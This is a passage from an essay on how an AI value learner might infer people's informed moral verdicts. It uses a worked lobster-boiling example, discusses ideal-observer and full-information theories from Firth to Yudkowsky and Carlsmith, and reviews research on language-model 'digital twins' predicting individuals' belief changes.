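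For the word "caused", the split can help interpret Alicke's experiment. A researcher could ask people how fast and how carefully they think the man was driving, and whether the accident would have happened at a lower speed. If the cocaine changes these answers, it has changed their beliefs about the accident, either because they infer something from it or because they want to blame him. If it changes only how willing they are to call him the cause, it has probably affected how they assign blame, and the learner should not try to correct their verdict with facts about the accident.

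Some philosophers doubt that such splits are possible. John McDowell argued that someone who did not share or at least understand the concerns behind a word such as "cruel" might be unable to predict how people would apply it to new cases, because the cases it applies to have nothing in common that can be described without those concerns. A learner can test this for a particular person and word by collecting the person's answers to the descriptive questions for many cases and checking how well they predict the person's use of the word in others. If they predict it badly, the learner should treat the word as part of the verdict. It can still use the descriptive answers, which it needs even if they don't define the word.

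Splitting a term does not protect the descriptive part from motivated belief. Barron and colleagues suggest that opponents of abortion might more readily believe a study claiming to show that a fetus feels pain than supporters of abortion rights would. If the learner asks whether a fetus feels pain instead of whether it is a person, the answer can still depend on the respondent's view of abortion.

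### Two versions of Ana

The original Ana thinks lobsters almost certainly feel nothing because she has picked up poor information. A second Ana, the motivated Ana, loves lobster and has always thought it fine to eat. She holds the same belief about lobsters, partly because it lets her go on thinking so. Her credence, her weight for pain and her benefit are the same as the original's, so at first the two women give the same verdict for what seems to be the same reason.

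Suppose the learner convinces both Anas that the accurate credence is 0.5. The original Ana then calls boiling lobsters wrong. The motivated Ana also accepts the new figure, but she soon comes to believe, falsely, that lobsters boiled alive taste far better than lobsters killed beforehand, which raises the benefit she sees from 20 to 60. The learner observes only that her verdict hasn't changed.

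| | Original Ana | Motivated Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Harm against benefit before the correction | 5 against 20: permissible | 5 against 20: permissible |
| Harm against benefit after the correction | 50 against 20: wrong | 50 against 60: permissible |
| Rating (benefit minus harm) before and after | 15, then −30 | 15, then 10 |
| Weight the learner infers for pain | 45 / 0.45 = 100 | 5 / 0.45 ≈ 11 |

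As before, the learner divides the fall in each woman's rating by the rise in her credence. This gives the right weight for the original Ana, but for the motivated Ana it gives about 11, close to Ben's weight of 10. The learner would wrongly conclude that she hardly cares about lobsters' pain and that she and Carla have a genuine value difference, when she gives pain the same weight as Carla does.

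Her verdict did rest on the belief that lobsters feel nothing, but correcting that belief changed other things too. Her informed verdict is also "wrong", like the original Ana's, because the accurate beliefs include one about taste. The origin of a false belief affects what a learner can conclude from correcting it, though the belief is false either way.

A learner that expects motivated beliefs can't give beliefs and values independent starting probabilities, as the model by Evans and colleagues did. It needs

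P(values, beliefs) = P(values) × P(beliefs | values)

Suppose that 40 percent of people who love lobster think lobsters almost certainly feel nothing, compared with 10 percent of people with no interest in eating them. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about three quarters of the lobster lovers who hold this belief would hold it because they love lobster. But the groups probably differ in other ways. Some people may have learned to love lobster only because they already believed that lobsters feel nothing, so the learner can't get the second probability from a survey alone.

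The learner would do better to collect data on which the two Anas should differ, most directly by measuring beliefs that the correction did not mention. Before and after telling each woman about lobster pain, it could ask how much boiling a lobster alive improves the taste, whether it prevents food poisoning and how quickly the lobster dies. Facts about nerves give the original Ana no reason to change her mind about the taste. If the motivated Ana's answers all shift in the direction that excuses the dinner, that is a sign of the kind of motivated belief Liu and Ditto found with their essays. A shift in only one answer would be weaker evidence, since she might have asked a cook.

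The learner can also change what Ana stands to gain. It could ask about an animal she never eats whose nervous system is much like a lobster's. If she knows how similar the two animals are, the original Ana should think them roughly equally likely to feel pain, while the motivated Ana has no reason to play down the pain of the one she doesn't eat. The learner could run a similar test, modelled on the study of people who expected to eat meat, by asking her about lobsters shortly before a lobster dinner and again on an ordinary day.

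Thaler's method would work here as well. Suppose each Ana estimates that a lobster stays conscious in boiling water for 30 seconds, and thinks the true figure is equally likely to be higher or lower. Each then has as much reason to trust a message that the figure is above 30 as a message that it is below. The motivated Ana will tend to find the second message more credible. The learner would need many such questions to detect this tendency in one person, because a single answer could easily be a slip.

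Once the learner finds the new belief about taste, it can correct that too. The motivated Ana may then accept that boiling lobsters alive is wrong, or she may find another reason. She may also run out of factual beliefs and say that she doesn't much mind what lobsters feel. Her weight would then seem to be 10. Perhaps it was always 10, and her beliefs had kept her from having to admit it. Or perhaps her wish to eat lobster, which used to influence her beliefs, has now lowered the weight itself.

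The learner can investigate this by asking her how large a benefit would justify the same pain when the meal is for somebody else and she gains nothing from it. If she answers 10 again, she is probably like Ben. If she answers 100 for other people's dinners and 10 for her own, the learner has two weights for one person, and her answers alone don't determine which to use. Rawls's rule that a judge must have nothing to gain from the answer would favour 100, but that rule comes from Rawls, and she might not accept it.

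## The idea of judging as one would with full information

Rawls looked for moral principles in the verdicts that careful people actually give. Other philosophers have defined a correct judgment, or a person's real interests, by what someone would conclude or want if they knew more. They start from the ordinary thought, described in the encyclopedia article *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, that it would be peculiar to disapprove of an act while believing that one is mistaken about the nonmoral facts. It would be just as odd for Ana to say that boiling lobsters is permissible but that she is probably wrong about whether they suffer.

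A value learner that works out people's informed verdicts relies on some version of this idea. The best-known versions differ in which facts they supply, who receives them, and whether the result is what the informed person would do or what they would advise someone else to do.

### Six accounts

In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if any *ideal observer* would approve of it. This observer knows all the nonmoral facts and can vividly imagine them, has no personal interest in the case, is dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth left out knowledge of moral facts because it would make his definition of rightness circular. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, stresses that in such theories the observer's approval makes the act right, rather than just recognizing that it already was.

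Firth's observer is nobody in particular, so Ana and Ben would have to consult the same one. Later accounts start from each person's own desires. Richard Brandt, who had earlier defended a version of the ideal observer, proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive *cognitive psychotherapy*, in which people repeatedly and vividly call to mind the relevant information available from the science of their day, without anyone rewarding, threatening or persuading them. Someone who has feared dogs since childhood might lose the fear by repeatedly thinking about how rarely dogs bite. If the fear survived, Brandt would count it as rational.

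The economist John Harsanyi wanted social policy to satisfy people's *true preferences*, meaning those they would have if they had all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a suitable state of mind for rational choice. His essay on the subject appears in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), and he later wrote of "informed preferences" in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*. He excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy or malice, however well informed they are. That exclusion is a moral judgment, so a learner that copied it would be doing more than correcting factual mistakes.

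To examine what people have reason to do, Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and has a bottle of petrol that he believes is gin. Williams denied that the man has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. In Williams's view, the man's reasons depend on what would motivate him if he deliberated soundly from his own desires, without the false belief. Sobel (2009) points out in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that Williams required only the absence of false beliefs, not full information.

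Peter Railton (1986) defines a person's good as what a fully and vividly informed version of that person, free of errors in reasoning, would want the actual person to want. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, illustrates why this differs from what the informed version wants for himself. A man who had tasted every wine might want an expensive bottle, but he wouldn't advise his actual self to buy one, because his actual self could not taste the difference.

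In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) applied this idea to the whole of humanity, as a goal for a very powerful AI system. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there. The diamond is in box B, and Fred would have chosen that box if he had known, so giving him box A would not really help him. Yudkowsky calls this informed wish Fred's *volition*. The AI, he proposed, should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish to be and had developed further together. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree.

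According to the LessWrong Wiki, Yudkowsky considered the essay obsolete almost immediately, but he kept the basic idea. His later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, begins with what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew.

| Account | What the person receives | Who receives it | What the result is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firth | All nonmoral facts, vividly imagined | An impartial observer | What the observer would approve of |
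| Brandt | The relevant information available at the time, repeatedly and vividly | The person | What they would still want |
| Harsanyi | All relevant facts, careful reasoning and a suitable state of mind | The person | What they would prefer |
| Williams | Corrections of false beliefs | The person | What they would be motivated to do |
| Railton | Full, vivid information about themselves and their situation | An informed version of the person | What that version would want the actual person to want |
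| Yudkowsky | More knowledge, faster thinking and further moral growth | Everyone | What they would want an AI to do, where they agree |

The difference between acting and advising can affect moral verdicts too. Suppose an omniscient Ana knew that lobsters feel nothing. She could boil one without qualms. But she might still say it would be wrong for the actual Ana to do so if the actual Ana thought there was an even chance of causing severe pain.

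### Why informed desires should count for more

Most of these philosophers thought that a person's desires make things good for that person. David Enoch argued in *Why Idealize?* (2005) that anyone who thinks this has no good reason to prefer informed desires to actual ones. New batteries can make a watch more accurate because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If it did, every reading would be correct and new batteries would be pointless. Similarly, if a person's desires determine what is good for them, it seems that more information cannot make those desires more accurate. Enoch suspected that philosophers require desires to be informed only so that their theories give more plausible answers.

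Sobel replies that a person can be right or wrong about what the option is like. People who test which ice cream someone likes best might clean the person's palate between tastes and vary the order of the flavours, so that each flavour makes an accurate impression. They don't need to know in advance which flavour should win. Sobel says that if someone wants a thing only because they have a false picture of it, their desire is in a sense not for that thing as it really is. In the same way, Ana approves of boiling an animal that almost certainly feels nothing, and the animal in the pot doesn't fit that description if the accurate credence that it feels something is 0.5.

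This reply gives a reason to correct false beliefs about an option. It is less clear that it gives a reason to supply every fact about every option, and most objections to these accounts concern that larger requirement.

### Can one mind compare every experience?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, had himself argued that the full-information approach is unworkable. His target was the view that a person's good depends on what they would prefer after fully understanding every life they could lead. The argument goes roughly as follows:

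1. To understand a possible life fully, a person must know what living it would be like.
2. For some experiences, descriptions are not enough, so the person must have the experience.
3. One mind would therefore have to live all the lives, either remembering the earlier ones or forgetting each before starting the next.
4. If it remembers them, the earlier lives change what the later ones are like.
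5. If it forgets them, it judges each life from a different point of view, and nothing guarantees a single point of view from which it can compare them all.

First kisses illustrate the fourth step. Someone who has had many kisses can't find out what another kiss would have been like as their first.

Connie Rosati reached a similar conclusion in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). In her example, someone must choose between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness. To appreciate either life fully, one normally has to be a certain sort of person already. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so completely between them that they might have no personality of their own with which to prefer either. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, objects that she shows only that trying to imagine such an adviser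 leads to difficult problems, not that one is impossible.

The best reply is probably to ask for less precision. People compare careers they have never had and cities they have never lived in, often well enough to avoid serious mistakes. If the informed person can't rank two very different lives, perhaps neither is better. Sobel seems to have some sympathy with modest versions of the idea. In 2009 he still considered his earlier objection serious, but he also still thought informed-desire accounts were the most plausible accounts of well-being available.

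Judging a particular act morally usually requires much less experience than ranking whole lives. Ana can judge whether boiling lobsters is wrong without knowing what it would be like to be a monk or a soldier. But the problem returns if she has to know what being boiled is like for a lobster, since no human could have that experience and remain the person whose verdict the learner wants.

### Would the informed person still speak for the actual one?

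In her other argument, Rosati grants that the fully informed adviser could exist. Her premise is that what is good for someone must connect with what they care about. To understand all of a person's options, the adviser may need emotional capacities that the person lacks, and these capacities can change what the adviser cares about. The person may then have no reason to care what the adviser wants for them.

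In Norlin's account of the argument, a woman freely points out her friends' faults. To grasp how uncomfortable this makes them, her fully informed adviser must feel empathy, and an empathetic adviser would probably want her to stop. But if the woman lacks empathy, the adviser's wish may not move her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of them would want it.

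Railton's account avoids the simplest form of this objection, because the adviser considers what would suit the actual person. However, Shemmer points out that the adviser then needs some standard for adjusting their own desires to fit someone else. Railton can't require the adviser to be benevolent, because being benevolent means wanting what is good for a person, and what is good for a person is what he was trying to define. Shemmer also imagines an adviser who converts to a religion after receiving all the facts, which permit the conversion but don't require it. The adviser now wants the actual person to convert too, yet it would be unreasonable for that person to convert just because they were told what the adviser wants.

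One reply to Rosati is that a desire can be unfamiliar without being alien. Sobel observes that people ask locals which restaurants are good, and don't feel threatened that the answer may change what they want. Another reply, from Beaulieu (1997), is that a person's ideals are part of what motivates them. If the woman who offends her friends admires considerate people, she already wants the adviser's greater empathy for herself. Even Rosati allows that the informed point of view can have authority if it addresses the concerns that led the person to seek it.

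These replies work best when the change is small or the person would welcome it. If the woman lacks empathy and doesn't want it, they give her little reason to defer. A value learner that reported her empathetic adviser's verdict as hers would be attributing someone else's values to her.

### Order, vividness and the choice of procedure

The same fact can affect people differently depending on how they learn it. David Velleman made this objection to Brandt's requirement of vividness in 1988. Words, pictures and film may each move a person to a different degree, and the fact itself does not determine which presentation is right.

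The order in which people learn things may also matter. Suppose Ben gives lobsters' pain a weight of 10, and his credence is 0.5. Full information would include a film of lobsters boiling, which would add 40 to the weight, and a month working in a restaurant kitchen, which would halve whatever weight he had by then.

| Order | Ben's final weight | Expected harm against benefit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
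| Film, then kitchen | (10 + 40) / 2 = 25 | 12.5 against 20 | permissible |
| Kitchen, then film | (10 / 2) + 40 = 45 | 22.5 against 20 | wrong |

Ben ends up with the same facts and experiences in both cases, and none of them misled him. So there is no single answer to what Ben would say with full information unless something determines the order.

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of them would value, which had been roughly Carlsmith's own best guess. He asks how to tell a procedure that improves someone's judgment from one that merely changes it. For example, an altruist learns that reading a certain novel would turn them into an egoist, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. They would now call this brainwashing, but after reading it they would think they had seen the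 truth. Carlsmith doubts that there is always an answer to whether the ideal version of such a person has read the novel.

Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure. The first is to give the person full information and rely on the facts. But someone who knows everything still has to settle conflicts between their desires and intuitions, and facts alone don't determine how. A being that knew everything would also be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain, who wants to fill the world with complex patterns of light for reasons the present Carlsmith can't understand. The present Carlsmith is tempted to choose a world of happy puppies instead.

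The second way is to use the procedure that the person actually favours. But people may be undecided about procedures too, or mistaken about them. Someone might, for example, endorse a procedure that would keep them ignorant forever. It is also unclear why a person's preferences about procedures should overrule all their other preferences.

Choosing the procedure that the idealized person would favour is circular, because we need a procedure to find out who that person is. Requiring the resulting person to approve of the procedure doesn't help much, since successful brainwashing could pass that test.

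Carlsmith also gives the best reply to his own worries. Many useful concepts have vague boundaries, and the different idealized versions of a person may agree on a lot. Few plausible versions of Carlsmith would devote their lives to eating bricks, so he would be making a mistake if he did. Similarly, a learner could report that Ben's verdict depends on the order and still be confident that Ben would never approve of boiling a lobster for no benefit.

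Carlsmith concludes that when idealized versions of a person disagree, they are candidate advisers, and the actual person must choose which to trust. This conclusion poses more of a problem for a value learner than for someone thinking about their own values. If the choice partly creates the person's values, a system that makes that choice for them is not discovering what they value.

Yudkowsky recognised some of these dangers. He used *spread* for cases where a person's extrapolated volition is unpredictable, *muddle* for cases where it contradicts itself, and *distance* for how hard it would be to explain to the actual person. Fred's wish for box B is at a short distance, because he would agree as soon as someone showed him the diamond. Yudkowsky wrote that in everyday life, a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree.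 He allowed the AI to go further, but wanted distant extrapolations to count much more towards preventing things than towards bringing them about.

### Can anyone know what an ideal observer would think?

Even if a fully informed person would give a definite verdict, we may be unable to find out what it is. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, in discussing Hume's ethics, describes the worry that we can't anticipate an ideal observer's reactions, because the observer would take into account subtle and long-term effects that nobody knows about. People who disagree about the actual effects of an act will also disagree about what the observer would think of it, so appealing to the observer won't settle their dispute.

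Kawall replies that we can predict how an omniscient observer would react without being omniscient, just as we can predict how a bat will react without being able to echolocate. We can be fairly sure that such an observer would condemn torture. We have no reason to think that the observer's opinion of a white lie depends on the weather on a distant planet, though it might. We don't need to be certain, since most philosophers no longer require certainty for knowledge of any kind. Kawall adds that ideal observer theories explain what makes acts right and need not provide a method for making decisions.

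Kawall's reply is convincing for torture, but less so for disputes in which the relevant facts are unknown. In the lobster case, for instance, an omniscient judge would know whether lobsters feel pain, so the judge's credence would be 1 or 0.

| Judge | At the accurate credence of 0.5 | Omniscient, if lobsters feel pain | Omniscient, if they feel nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 against 20: wrong | 100 against 20: wrong | 0 against 20: permissible |
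| Ben | 5 against 20: permissible | 10 against 20: permissible | 0 against 20: permissible |
| Carla | 50 against 20: wrong | 100 against 20: wrong | 0 against 20: permissible |

We can predict what Ben would judge if he were omniscient, but for Ana and Carla the best available evidence gives only an even chance that they would condemn the act if they were omniscient. A value learner also can't rely on Kawall's distinction between explaining what makes an act right and deciding what to do, because it needs an answer it can use. It does better to give people the credence that the evidence supports, as Brandt did when he limited the information in his account to what was available at the time.

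### Replacing only the false premises

A learner can identify the factual beliefs behind a verdict, correct the false ones, and leave the person's values unchanged, which requires much less than full information. This narrower proposal is close to Williams's treatment of the petrol example, and it is how Ana's informed verdict has been defined throughout the lobster example. Ben's relevant belief is already accurate, so the learner doesn't need to predict how he would judge after working in a kitchen.

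Enoch's objection has little force against this proposal. Whether lobsters feel pain does not depend on what Ana believes or wants, so her belief can be right or wrong, just as a watch can. The learner doesn't have to assume that the weight Ana gives to pain should match anything.

The narrow proposal also avoids most of the other difficulties. Nobody has to live every possible life and compare them, as in Sobel's argument. Ana doesn't acquire new emotional capacities, so there is little of the gap Rosati describes between the person and the adviser. Norlin similarly notes that Rosati's arguments apply only to *full* information, and that Rosati might accept an account limited to what a person is capable of knowing. Since the learner supplies only a few facts, it has fewer opportunities to change the result by choosing their order.

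However, the narrow proposal leaves many apparent mistakes uncorrected. Carlsmith lists eight cases in which a person's present attitudes seem mistaken. Only one is a straightforward factual mistake about how to get what the person wants. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot that feels nothing. In another, Betty doesn't realise that she supports a cause to impress a friend. Correcting her belief about her motives might count as replacing a false premise.

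The other cases are harder to fit in because neither person needs a new fact. Denny already knows that a donation would save several lives, but he would rather buy a piano because he doesn't imagine those lives vividly. Giovanni thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but permissible to buy the suit when the money could save a distant child, and he sees no morally relevant difference between the two choices. A learner that used the narrow proposal would report Denny's and Giovanni's verdicts unchanged, though it could add that Giovanni's are inconsistent.

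### What the narrow version leaves unsolved

Beliefs are connected, so the learner can't always replace just one. When Ana changes her mind about lobsters, she may have to change it about crabs too, which is a small adjustment. The inquisitor who favoured suppressing heretics because heresy damns people is a much harder case. If his belief is false, replacing it would probably mean replacing his beliefs about God, the Church and the purpose of his own life, and he might not recognise the person who remained. Rosati's objection then applies again in full. Yudkowsky's idea of distance is useful because it allows for degrees. The inquisitor's corrected view is much further from his present one than Ana's is from hers, so the learner should be much less confident in calling the inquisitor's corrected verdict his own.

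People also make mistakes because they lack a belief, not because they hold a false one. In one of Sobel's examples, a person would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no desire to. Similarly, a dinner guest might approve of boiling lobsters without ever having wondered whether they feel anything. If the learner supplied every missing fact that might change the guest's verdict, it would soon be applying the full-information standard again. It could instead supply facts only about questions that already matter to the guest. It can identify those questions by varying the facts of the case and seeing whether the guest's verdict changes.

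The hardest remaining problem is how to keep someone's values fixed while their beliefs change. Carlsmith contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose goal of making paperclips is written in a particular place in its program. We could give Clippy any amount of knowledge and check that the goal was still there, but people's values aren't written in any such place. When Ana really accepts that lobsters may suffer, the thought might distress her so much that her weight for pain rises from 100 to 300, which raises her expected harm from 50 to 150. If the benefit is 20, she says "wrong" with either weight. If the benefit were 100, the verdict calculated from her present values would be "permissible", but she would actually say "wrong".

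Either verdict could arguably count as what Ana would conclude with accurate information. The calculated verdict fits the narrow proposal better, because the other reflects a change in her values as well as her beliefs. But calculating it requires Ana to have had a single definite weight to begin with, and the motivated Ana may not have had one. Economists have similarly doubted whether people have "purified" preferences beneath their mistakes.

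The learner must still find accurate beliefs to replace the false ones, but this is a smaller task than predicting an omniscient observer's verdicts.

### Parfit's hope of convergence

If full information brought everyone to the same moral view, many of these difficulties would matter less. The order in which people learned the facts would make no lasting difference, and it would hardly matter whose informed version a learner consulted. The British philosopher Derek Parfit defended a similar hope. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 1984 that people had pursued secular moral reasoning for only a relatively short time, and that religion had held back moral inquiry much as it had once held back science. He therefore thought it was too early to conclude from disagreement among moral philosophers that there are no moral truths, and not irrational to hope that they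 would come to agree as scientists do.

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit made the stronger claim that nearly everyone would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, carefully considered the arguments and were free from distorting influences. These conditions include much more than information. Parfit needed the claim because he believed that there are moral truths and that people can recognise them by thinking. If people still disagreed deeply in ideal conditions, it would be hard to maintain that they have this ability.

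Some of the other accounts also depend on agreement. If ideal observers reacted differently to the same act, it would not count as right under Firth's definition. Yudkowsky's proposal requires at least partial agreement, since the AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere. The LessWrong Wiki lists as one of the proposal's main problems that human values may not converge. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave options open where humanity's future wishes are unpredictable. If those wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate at all, he wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely.

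A learner that replaces only false premises works out each person's informed verdict separately, so it doesn't need people to agree. If Ben and Carla still disagree after their false premises are replaced, Firth's account leaves open which of them the ideal observer would side with, but the learner can record the disagreement as a difference in values.

Parfit could answer that Ben has the facts but hasn't thought hard enough about why a lobster's pain should count for so little. Parfit may be right, and the narrow proposal still lets anyone put that argument to Ben. If Ben then raised his weight for pain from 10 to 50, his expected harm would be 25 and he would call the act wrong. The learner should record that Ben changed his mind after hearing an argument, not that his earlier verdict rested on a false belief about lobsters.

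## Ways to compute an informed verdict

Suppose a value learner knows that Ana puts the chance that lobsters feel pain at 0.05 and that the evidence supports 0.5. It still has to work out what her verdict would be if she used 0.5. It can calculate the verdict from her values (*substitution*), predict what she would say after learning the facts (*simulation*), or tell her the facts and ask her again (*consultation*).

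Substitution produces the last column of the original lobster table. The learner infers Ana's weight for pain and her benefit, replaces her credence with the accurate one, and recomputes. The result is 50 for the pain against 20 for the benefit, so the informed verdict is "wrong".

Simulation requires a model of how Ana responds, today usually a language model. The learner gives the model her earlier answers, perhaps an interview with her, and the evidence about lobsters, then asks it to answer as she would after reading that evidence. The model doesn't have to represent a credence or a weight, so it might capture things the inequality leaves out, such as a refusal to weigh cruelty against benefits. But if it predicts that she would answer "wrong", the learner can't easily tell whether the prediction came from Ana's values or from what people in general say about lobsters.

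In consultation, the learner shows Ana the evidence, checks that she has understood it, asks for her credence again and then asks for her verdict. This is the best way to find out what she would say, but it takes up her time, so a learner that makes thousands of decisions can't ask her about each one. It also can't ask people who have died or whom it can no longer reach.

### Where the methods disagree

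All three methods return the verdict "wrong" if the learner has learned Ana's values correctly, its model of her is accurate, and she accepts the evidence without changing her values. The table shows what happens when one of these conditions fails. It assumes the simulation correctly predicts what she would say.

| What happens | Substitution | Simulation and consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | 50 against 20: wrong | 50 against 20: wrong |
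| Learning the facts lowers her weight for pain to 30 | 50 against 20: wrong | 15 against 20: permissible |
| The learner wrongly infers a weight of 30 | 15 against 20: permissible | 50 against 20: wrong |
| She doubts the evidence, and her credence rises only to 0.1 | 50 against 20: wrong | 10 against 20: permissible |

Her weight might fall because she doesn't want to give up lobster, as may have happened to the motivated Ana. The learner might also infer the wrong weight because it misestimates her original credence. She switches verdicts at a benefit of 5, so if the learner estimates that her credence was 1/6, it will divide 5 by 1/6 and get a weight of 30.

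Consultation gives the right answer when the learner has inferred the wrong values. Substitution gives the right answer when Ana rejects the evidence, because her informed verdict depends on accurate beliefs, which she still lacks. When learning changes her values, the learner should report the answers from both methods.

The learner can find out which case it is in by asking a few extra questions. After the consultation, it can ask Ana for her credence that lobsters feel pain and for the smallest benefit that would justify boiling one. If she says 0.1 and 10, her weight is still 100 (10 / 0.1) and she simply doubts the evidence. If she says 0.5 and 15, her weight is now 30 (15 / 0.5). The learner can tell whether her weight changed or was 30 all along only if, before the consultation, it asked her the same question about a lobster that certainly feels pain.

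In a simulation, the learner must also choose whether to tell the model that Ana has *read* the evidence or that she *believes* the chance of pain is 0.5. The first instruction makes the model predict the result of a consultation, including any refusal to believe the evidence. The second produces a prediction closer to her informed verdict, but nobody can check that prediction directly against what she says unless she comes to hold that belief.

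### How well language models predict individuals

Researchers call a language model that answers as a particular person a *digital twin*. People don't always repeat their own answers, so researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by the person's consistency when answering the same questions again. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues in which participants answered again after two weeks. Twins given interviews with the participants scored 0.83 on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 0.80 on a personality test, and 0.66 on economic games. Adding survey answers raised the General Social Survey score to 0.86.

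Another dataset covers 2,058 Americans and hundreds of questions. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), its basic digital twins gave the right answer 71.7 percent of the time, or 87.7 percent of the human benchmark. This implies that the people repeated about 82 percent of their own answers. But the twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects the researchers tested.

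The twins are less personal than these scores suggest. In Park's study, a model that knew only a participant's demographic details scored 0.74 on the survey, so the interviews and earlier answers added just 0.12. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models with a low average error in predicting personality often stayed close to the population norm or to their own defaults. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, and only for some traits. In one test in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), people averaged 3.58 on a scale and their twins 3.57, but the twins differed less from one another than the people did.

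This is a serious problem for informed verdicts, because the learner has to learn how Ana differs from Ben. Both say "permissible" now, and a model of a typical person's reaction to the evidence will predict that both change their verdicts or that neither does.

Moral verdicts have the same problem where people disagree. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 1,618 everyday dilemmas and nearly 52,000 verdicts on them from users of an internet forum. They asked language models about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it, and compared the shares of "acceptable" answers. The models matched people well when almost everyone agreed. A panel of several models had the best results overall, but when people were evenly split, its share still differed from theirs by about 30 percentage points. It was typically near 20 or 80 percent instead of 50.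 Instructing a model to answer as someone of a particular age and gender did not help.

Russo and colleagues compared groups, not individuals. Predicting individuals' moral verdicts also requires careful scoring. *SOLAR* (2025), which describes a method for predicting the verdicts of particular Reddit users, mentions two users who called acts unacceptable less than 8 percent of the time. A program that always predicted "acceptable" for them would be right more than 92 percent of the time without using any information about their values.

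### Predicting changes of mind

To simulate an informed verdict, a model has to predict how someone will respond to information, and current models do this much worse than they predict survey answers. Chen, Chen and Li (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, using a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. The researchers paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts and had eight models judge each reply as if they had written the post. The models were wrong 41 to 46 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

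The models did no better on posts about facts than on posts about values or policies. They also agreed with one another more than with the people, so combining several models would probably not help much. The test was somewhat unfair, since the models knew nothing about the people beyond their posts, and a reply may have failed because nobody read it.

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, gave the models more information. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, before and after reading three comments on each. Six models then simulated each participant, using the person's first answer, familiarity with the topic, demographic details and personality scores, along with the same comments.

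The models' predictions of the second answer were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. Five of the six models had no detectable bias in either direction. The simulated people changed their minds more often than the real ones, but by smaller amounts. The models' rankings of which comments a person would find convincing were unrelated to the person's own rankings. All the models failed when they also had to guess the first answer. Removing the demographic details and personality scores made no consistent difference.

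Small changes in wording also affected some models. When Gemini 3 Flash was given the statement that everyone should receive a basic income, its simulated people lowered their support by an average of 0.54 points after reading the comments, compared with 0.05 points when it was given the opposite statement. The real participants shifted by similar amounts with either wording.

In 2017, South Korea asked a panel of citizens to consider balanced information and decide whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Among those who took a side, 57.0 percent were in favour at first, 59.3 percent after presentations and reading, and 59.2 percent after three days of discussion. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 498 simulated citizens based on real respondents' records, using six models, including a version of GPT-6.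 Initial support ranged from 29 to 89 percent, depending on the model. Reading summaries of both sides' arguments lowered support in five of the six models, by as much as 28 points, whereas the real panel had become slightly more favourable. After simulated debates, a majority in all six models favoured stopping construction.

The setup may explain part of the mismatch. The simulated citizens had short summaries instead of the full materials, their profiles contained only five facts about each person, and the models answered with reasoning turned off. Still, the results give little evidence that current language models can stand in for people who have learned something new.

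### An experiment that would test informed verdicts

No published study seems to have predicted how particular people would answer a moral question after learning accurate facts, then given them those facts and checked the predictions. Pohl and colleagues come closest, but their participants read opinions from Reddit, and most of the topics were not moral. Jang and colleagues could compare only group percentages, because the organisers never released individuals' later answers.

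The missing experiment would extend the earlier proposal to fit each person's weights and then inform a random half of the group. It would make the different methods compete:

1. Choose a well-established fact that many people get wrong and that bears directly on a verdict. The small share of estates that owe estate tax would work well, but the size of the immigrant population, which hardly affects attitudes, would not.
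2. Record each person's belief about the fact, their rating of the policy, and their ratings of several similar cases in which the fact is stipulated.
3. Before anyone learns anything, predict each person's later rating by substitution and by simulation.
4. Give the fact to a random half of the people, then ask everyone for their belief and their rating again. The uninformed half shows how much answers drift without any information.
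5. Compare the predictions with the informed people's answers. Look separately at those who accepted the fact and those who didn't.

The predictions should also beat simple rules, such as that nobody changes their rating or that everyone changes it by the same amount. Another useful comparison is with small statistical models, as in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which used 40 decisions from each of 132 people about which patient should receive a kidney. The study gave a language model 20 of each person's decisions, had it predict the rest, and fitted small statistical models to the same 20. If a simple statistical model predicts Ana's new verdict as well as a language model does, the language model has probably not learned much about her.

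If substitution did well among people who accepted the fact, that would be good evidence that the learner had inferred their values correctly. If substitution did badly and simulation did well, learning the fact may have changed their values too, or the formula may omit something they care about.

### What Ana would say and what is true

A learner needs to estimate both what Ana believes about lobster pain and what the evidence supports. A system can be good at predicting what people believe but bad at reporting the truth, or the reverse.

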